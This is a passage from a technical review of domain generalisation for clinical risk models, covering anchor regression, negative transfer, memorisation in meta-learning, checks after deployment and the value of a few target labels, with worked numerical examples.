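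The nine intensive-care databases of Londschien and colleagues allow a larger comparison between pooled training and a method built for new domains. Anchor regression adds a penalty on the average error in each source database:

$$\sum_{e}\Big[\sum_{i\in e}(y_i-\hat y_i)^2+(\gamma-1)\,n_e\,\bar r_e^{\,2}\Big].$$

Here $n_e$ is the number of records in database $e$ and $\bar r_e$ is the model's average error there. Setting $\gamma=1$ gives ordinary pooled training. For linear models, a larger $\gamma$ protects against shifts that are similar to those among the sources but are larger.

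For predicting creatinine a day ahead, a version with boosted trees had a squared error about 1% lower than pooled training at four of the databases and about 3% lower at the Chinese children's hospital. Londschien and colleagues estimate that matching these gains with local data alone would sometimes take about twice as many patients. But the gains come from looking at the results for many values of $\gamma$, which is hard to choose without target labels. Choosing it by leaving out one source database at a time typically gave a value between 1 and 4, which was too small for the most unusual targets.

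The penalty would have no effect in the running example. With $a$ as the guess at the baseline, each hospital contributes $n_e[1+\gamma(a_e-a)^2]$ on average, so the best $a$ is the same for every $\gamma$. The penalty helps only where the model can make its errors more equal across domains by using its inputs differently.

Methods for new domains look better in *Discovering Hierarchy-Grounded Domains with Adaptive Granularity for Clinical Domain Generalization* (2025), which tests readmission models at unseen American institutions. AUPRC in the table is the area under the precision-recall curve, which suits rare outcomes. UdonCare, the paper's own method, uses medical code hierarchies to help define domains.

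| Method | AUPRC | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 12.0% | 51.3% |
| MLDG | 14.8% | 54.3% |
| IRM | 15.7% | 58.3% |
| UdonCare | 18.4% | 62.1% |
| Oracle | 22.7% | 69.3% |

MLDG closed about a quarter of the AUPRC gap between the base model and the oracle, and UdonCare closed about 60%. However, the base model's AUROC was 51.3%, barely better than chance. The merged Dutch model reached 71.1% for a similar outcome at a hospital it had not seen, although the records and outcome definition were different. Because the baseline was so weak, it is unclear how much a well-tuned pooled model would have gained.

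Predicted risks can also be wrong when a model still ranks patients acceptably. A hospital that checks only the AUROC would miss this, because the AUROC measures only ranking. *Comparing conventional and Bayesian workflows for clinical outcome prediction modelling* tested models of severe COVID-19 on whole hospitals held out from training. Calibration, the agreement between predicted and actual rates, was reasonable on the training data but clearly weak at the held-out hospitals.

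Sometimes the definition of the label has to change between databases. Londschien and colleagues define circulatory failure by high lactate and low blood pressure, but two of the Chinese databases contain very few blood pressure readings. Almost every event there would have been positive under the original definition, so they had to write a different rule for negative events. The share of positive labels ranges from 1.2% at the children's hospital to 17.8% in the large American database, and it is unclear how much of that difference is medical. In this case, the problem could be spotted without any outcome data because the blood pressure column was nearly empty.

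### Sources unlike the target

*Meta-Learning to Address Data Shift in Time Series Classification* (Myren, Parikh and Klein, 2026) used earthquake detection to test whether it helps to collect training sources that are as varied as possible. It simulated 243 tasks by varying five properties of the signal and its surroundings, such as the type of seismic source, and hid each signal in real noise. The training tasks came from one part of these tasks, and the test tasks came from a dissimilar part and from a separate set of real earthquakes.

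One study compared drawing all training tasks equally often with drawing equally often from each branch of a similarity tree. The second method, which gives a more diverse selection, did worse on simulated test tasks but better on real earthquakes. In both cases, the better selection was the one whose tasks were on average more similar to the test tasks. These are only two comparisons, and every method adapted to each test task with labels, so the result is evidence about how to choose training tasks, not directly about zero-shot prediction.

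The similarity measure also requires target labels. Myren and colleagues computed it by training a separate model on each task, including the target, and comparing the models' internal representations. Even with those labels the measure was imperfect, because the real earthquakes scored as moderately similar to the simulated ones, but models adapted much more slowly to the real ones.

Suppose that the hospitals in the running example come in two equally common kinds, with average baselines of 8.5 and 11.5 and a variance of 1.75 within each kind. The total variance is still 4.

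| Source hospitals | Expected squared error at the target |
|---|---|
| 4 of the target's kind | 3.2 |
| 20 of each kind | 5.0 |
| 2 of each kind | 5.4 |
| 4 of the other kind | 12.2 |

If the analyst knows what kind of hospital the target is, training on four hospitals of that kind gives lower error than training on forty varied ones. Otherwise, training on four hospitals of a single kind gives an average error of 7.7, and the forty varied hospitals are the safer choice.

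Learning from source tasks can also make predictions on the target worse. *Bayesian Meta-Learning with Expert Feedback for Task-Shift Adaptation through Causal Embeddings* (Mäkinen, Loría and Kaski, 2026) defines negative transfer as a method's error on the target minus the error of a model trained only on the target's own labels. In the paper's simulations, a meta-learner that pulls every task towards one shared centre did increasingly worse than the target-only model as the target moved away from the sources. A version that judged the similarity of tasks from correlations performed best when the target resembled the sources, but it also got worse as the shift grew. A version that used the tasks' causal structure kept its advantage throughout, but in that experiment it was given the target's true position among the tasks.

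On real records, the harm was smaller. In one test, models adapted from other diseases predicted heart attacks in the UK Biobank, a large British health study. A model trained only on heart-attack data had an AUROC of 0.704. Three standard meta-learners reached 0.695 to 0.701, a difference within the noise. Mäkinen and colleagues' method reached 0.677 to 0.693 when a simulated expert placed heart attack relative to other diseases by answering questions such as whether it resembles disease A more than disease B. The method reached 0.705 to 0.714 when the placement came directly from a larger dataset that included heart attack. For the other three diseases tested, the standard meta-learners generally did better than models trained only on the target disease.

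How far off must the sources be before they do harm? In the running example, suppose an analyst has $k$ target labels and believes that baselines average $m$ with variance 4, whereas hospitals like the target really average $m+b$. Combining the labels with the belief gives an expected error of

$$1+\frac{16k+4+b^2}{(4k+1)^2},$$

and using the labels alone gives $1+1/k$. The first is larger when $b^2>4+1/k$, which means that the sources do harm once their average is off by a little more than one standard deviation of the baselines. If it is off by 5, as in the earlier table of mismatched pretraining tasks, one label gives an error of 2.0 by itself and 2.8 in combination with the belief. With ten labels the difference almost disappears.

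Without target labels there is no target-only model, so nobody can calculate negative transfer. The useful comparison is with what the hospital already does, such as leaving the decision to its doctors.

### Memorised training domains

A meta-learner can also overfit the domains themselves. Yin, Tucker and colleagues identified this problem in few-shot learning in *Meta-Learning without Memorization* (2019). In one experiment, each task is an object, and the model has to predict how far the object has been turned from its standard position, using 15 labelled images of the object to work out what that position is. With only 50 training objects, however, a network can memorise the standard position of each, recognise the object and ignore the labelled images, which doesn't work for a new object.

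When predicting angles for 15 new objects, on a scale from 0 to 10, MAML had a squared error of 5.39. Penalising the information stored in some of the weights reduced the error to 2.26, while ordinary penalties on the weights helped much less. In a test with 20 kinds of handwritten character and one example of each, MAML was right 7.8% of the time and the penalised version 83.3%. Guessing would be right 5% of the time.

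The networks that memorised had lower training error than those that learned to adapt, so training error gave no warning. Yin and colleagues suggest that a better sign is high accuracy on the training tasks before any adaptation, together with low accuracy on new tasks. Unstable results are another sign, as MAML's error varied by 1.31 between runs, compared with 0.09 for the penalised version.

*Meta-Learning Requires Meta-Augmentation* (2020) distinguishes memorisation from "learner overfitting", in which the model does use the labelled examples, but in a way that suits only the training tasks. To prevent memorisation, the paper randomises each task's labels so that no single model can fit all the tasks.

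The warning sign Yin and colleagues recommend, good performance before adaptation, needs care in zero-shot prediction, because MLDG and pooled training never adapt and are supposed to do well without it. The concern is that the model may have stored facts about each source hospital instead of learning something general, like the model in the previous section that recognised hospitals from quirks in their records. Randomising the labels would not prevent this. If each hospital's outcomes all moved up or down by a random amount that averages zero, a model without labelled examples to read would still minimise its squared error by recalling each hospital's average.

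A method that uses a domain description or a batch of unlabelled records can also be tested by giving the model another hospital's description or batch. If the predictions hardly change, the model ignores this information and is in effect the same as one trained on pooled data.

### Checks before use and monitoring after it

| Failure | Check on the source data | What the target's inputs can reveal | What takes target outcomes |
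|---|---|---|---|
| A shortcut reverses | Compare each feature's link to the outcome between sources; shuffle the feature | At best, an unusual mix of familiar cases | The direction of the link |
| One patient group has a different outcome rate | Hold out each hospital and compare predicted with actual rates in every group | The size of the group | The group's rate |
| Sites define or record things differently | Compare units, definitions and missing values | Empty or oddly scaled columns | Differences in how staff record the outcome |
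| The sources are unlike the target | Look at the worst held-out hospital, not the average | Distance from the sources | Whether the distance matters |
| The model has memorised its domains | Compare new patients with new hospitals; swap the descriptions | Nothing | The size of the error |

Monitoring inputs alone cannot detect a wrong baseline or a reversed link unless the change also alters the mix of inputs, as it did in the test that flagged large batches of recoloured digits. A description similar to a source domain's does not guarantee accurate predictions either, as the gene perturbations showed.

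Once a model is in use, a hospital can still track missing values, the distribution of each input, the average predicted risk and the share of patients above the alert threshold. A sudden change in any of these usually means a broken data feed or a new kind of patient.

A total count of outcomes can be an easy-to-obtain substitute for individual labels. Many hospitals know how many patients returned to intensive care last year even if nobody has linked the returns to individual records. In the running example, the average outcome and the average severity score together determine $a_T$ almost exactly. At the third Dutch hospital, a total would have shown the gap between the predicted 8.1% and the actual 5.9%.

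But correcting for the total would have caused a new error. Multiplying every prediction by 5.9/8.1 lowers the predicted rate for heart-surgery patients from 6.8% to 5.0%, closer to the true 2.2%. It also lowers the predicted rate for everyone else from 9.3% to 6.8%, when 9.2% of them had the outcome. Separate totals for the two groups would have avoided this error.

Detecting a wrong rate takes more labels when the outcome is rare. Suppose the hospital had followed 200 heart-surgery patients for a week each. If the predicted rate of 6.8% were correct, the chance of seven or fewer having the outcome would be less than 5%. At the true rate of 2.2%, it is about 92%. So this check would very probably have exposed the error.

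It's best to collect patient outcomes before doctors see the predictions. If doctors keep a flagged patient in intensive care longer and the patient recovers, the record shows a false alarm even though the prediction may have been right.

### What a few target labels are worth

In the running example with four sources and no target labels, the target's baseline has a variance of $4(1+\tfrac14)=5$ around the source average $\bar a$. A target patient with a recorded outcome gives $r=y-\beta x=a_T+\varepsilon$, a measurement of the baseline with variance 1. To combine independent sources of information, add their precisions, the reciprocals of their variances. With $k$ labels the precision is $\tfrac15+k$, so the expected error is

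$$1+\frac{1}{\tfrac15+k}.$$

| Target labels | Four sources | Unlimited sources | No sources, slope known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 5 | – |
| 1 | 1.83 | 1.80 | 2 |
| 2 | 1.45 | 1.44 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |

One label helps far more than any number of extra source hospitals. After that label, the source hospitals add little information about the baseline. They mainly contribute the slope $\beta$, which the example assumes they have already supplied.

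With one label, the best prediction is $(\bar a+5r)/6$. If the four hospitals average 10 and the first patient gives $r=15$, the prediction is 14.2. These weights depend on the between-domain variance, which is hard to estimate from four hospitals. If the analyst estimates the variance as 0.3 instead of the true 4, near the bottom of the range expected with four hospitals, the prediction stays too close to 10 and the expected error is 3.7. If the analyst estimates it as 12.5, near the top of the range, the expected error is 1.9. An analyst who is unsure should therefore assume that hospitals differ a lot.

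Londschien and colleagues apply the same idea to models with many parameters by fitting the target's labels while penalising the squared distance between the new parameters and the source model's. In the running example, a penalty weight of 0.2 gives exactly the estimate above. For boosted trees, they keep the structure of each tree and update only the values at its leaves, which takes fewer labels than learning new trees.

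In their data, however, the source model worked best unchanged when there were very few target patients. One reason is that refitting changes many parameters at once, whereas the running example changes one. Another is that real databases differ less from one another, relative to the variation between patients, than the hospitals in the example do. The number of labels needed to halve the uncertainty about a baseline is roughly the noise variance divided by the between-domain variance, which is less than one label in the running example. For log-lactate, the variance is about 0.03 between the averages of the nine databases and about 0.4 between measurements within a database, so roughly 15 measurements from different patients are needed. This is only a rough guide because the inputs explain part of both variances.

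Rare outcomes require even more labels. If the outcome rate among heart-surgery patients averages 4% across hospitals, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the noise variance per patient is 0.038 and the between-hospital variance is 0.0004, so halving the uncertainty about one hospital's rate takes about 100 labelled patients.

When domains differ less, outside data remain useful even with more local data. Londschien and colleagues cite earlier work on intensive-care data in which quadrupling the outside data helped about as much as doubling the local data. For most of their own larger databases, outside data stopped helping only once there were 10,000 to 50,000 local patients.

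### One unknown number or a whole rule

The first label is valuable in the running example because the sources determine everything except one number, and every target patient provides information about that number. This is consistent with the theorem of Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu, in which a few target labels barely reduce the source data required, because more about the target is unknown in their setting.

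In the theorem's hardest cases, the source data leave an entire rule undetermined. Suppose the target has 50 equally common kinds of patient that no source hospital treats, and each kind has its own yes/no answer, so a label for one kind gives no information about the other 49. Guessing gives an error rate of 50%. Two labels reduce it to 48%, and reducing it to 10% takes 40 labels even if the outcomes contain no noise. If the outcomes are noisy, getting within 10 percentage points of the lowest possible error may take on the order of a hundred labels per kind, or about 5,000 in total.

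Before collecting labels, an analyst should ask how many separate things about the target are unknown. At the third Dutch hospital, probably one or two things were unknown, since correcting the rate for heart-surgery patients would have fixed most of the problem. A children's hospital borrowing a model from hospitals for adults may need a new prediction rule. In that case, a few dozen labels will show that the model is wrong but won't be enough to fix it.

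The labels should come from a random sample of patients, with extra ones from any group that the sources cover badly. Labelling only the patients the model flags would leave out those it misses. If the hospital records the model's prediction for each patient before using that patient's outcome to update the model, it can use the same labels to correct the model and test it.
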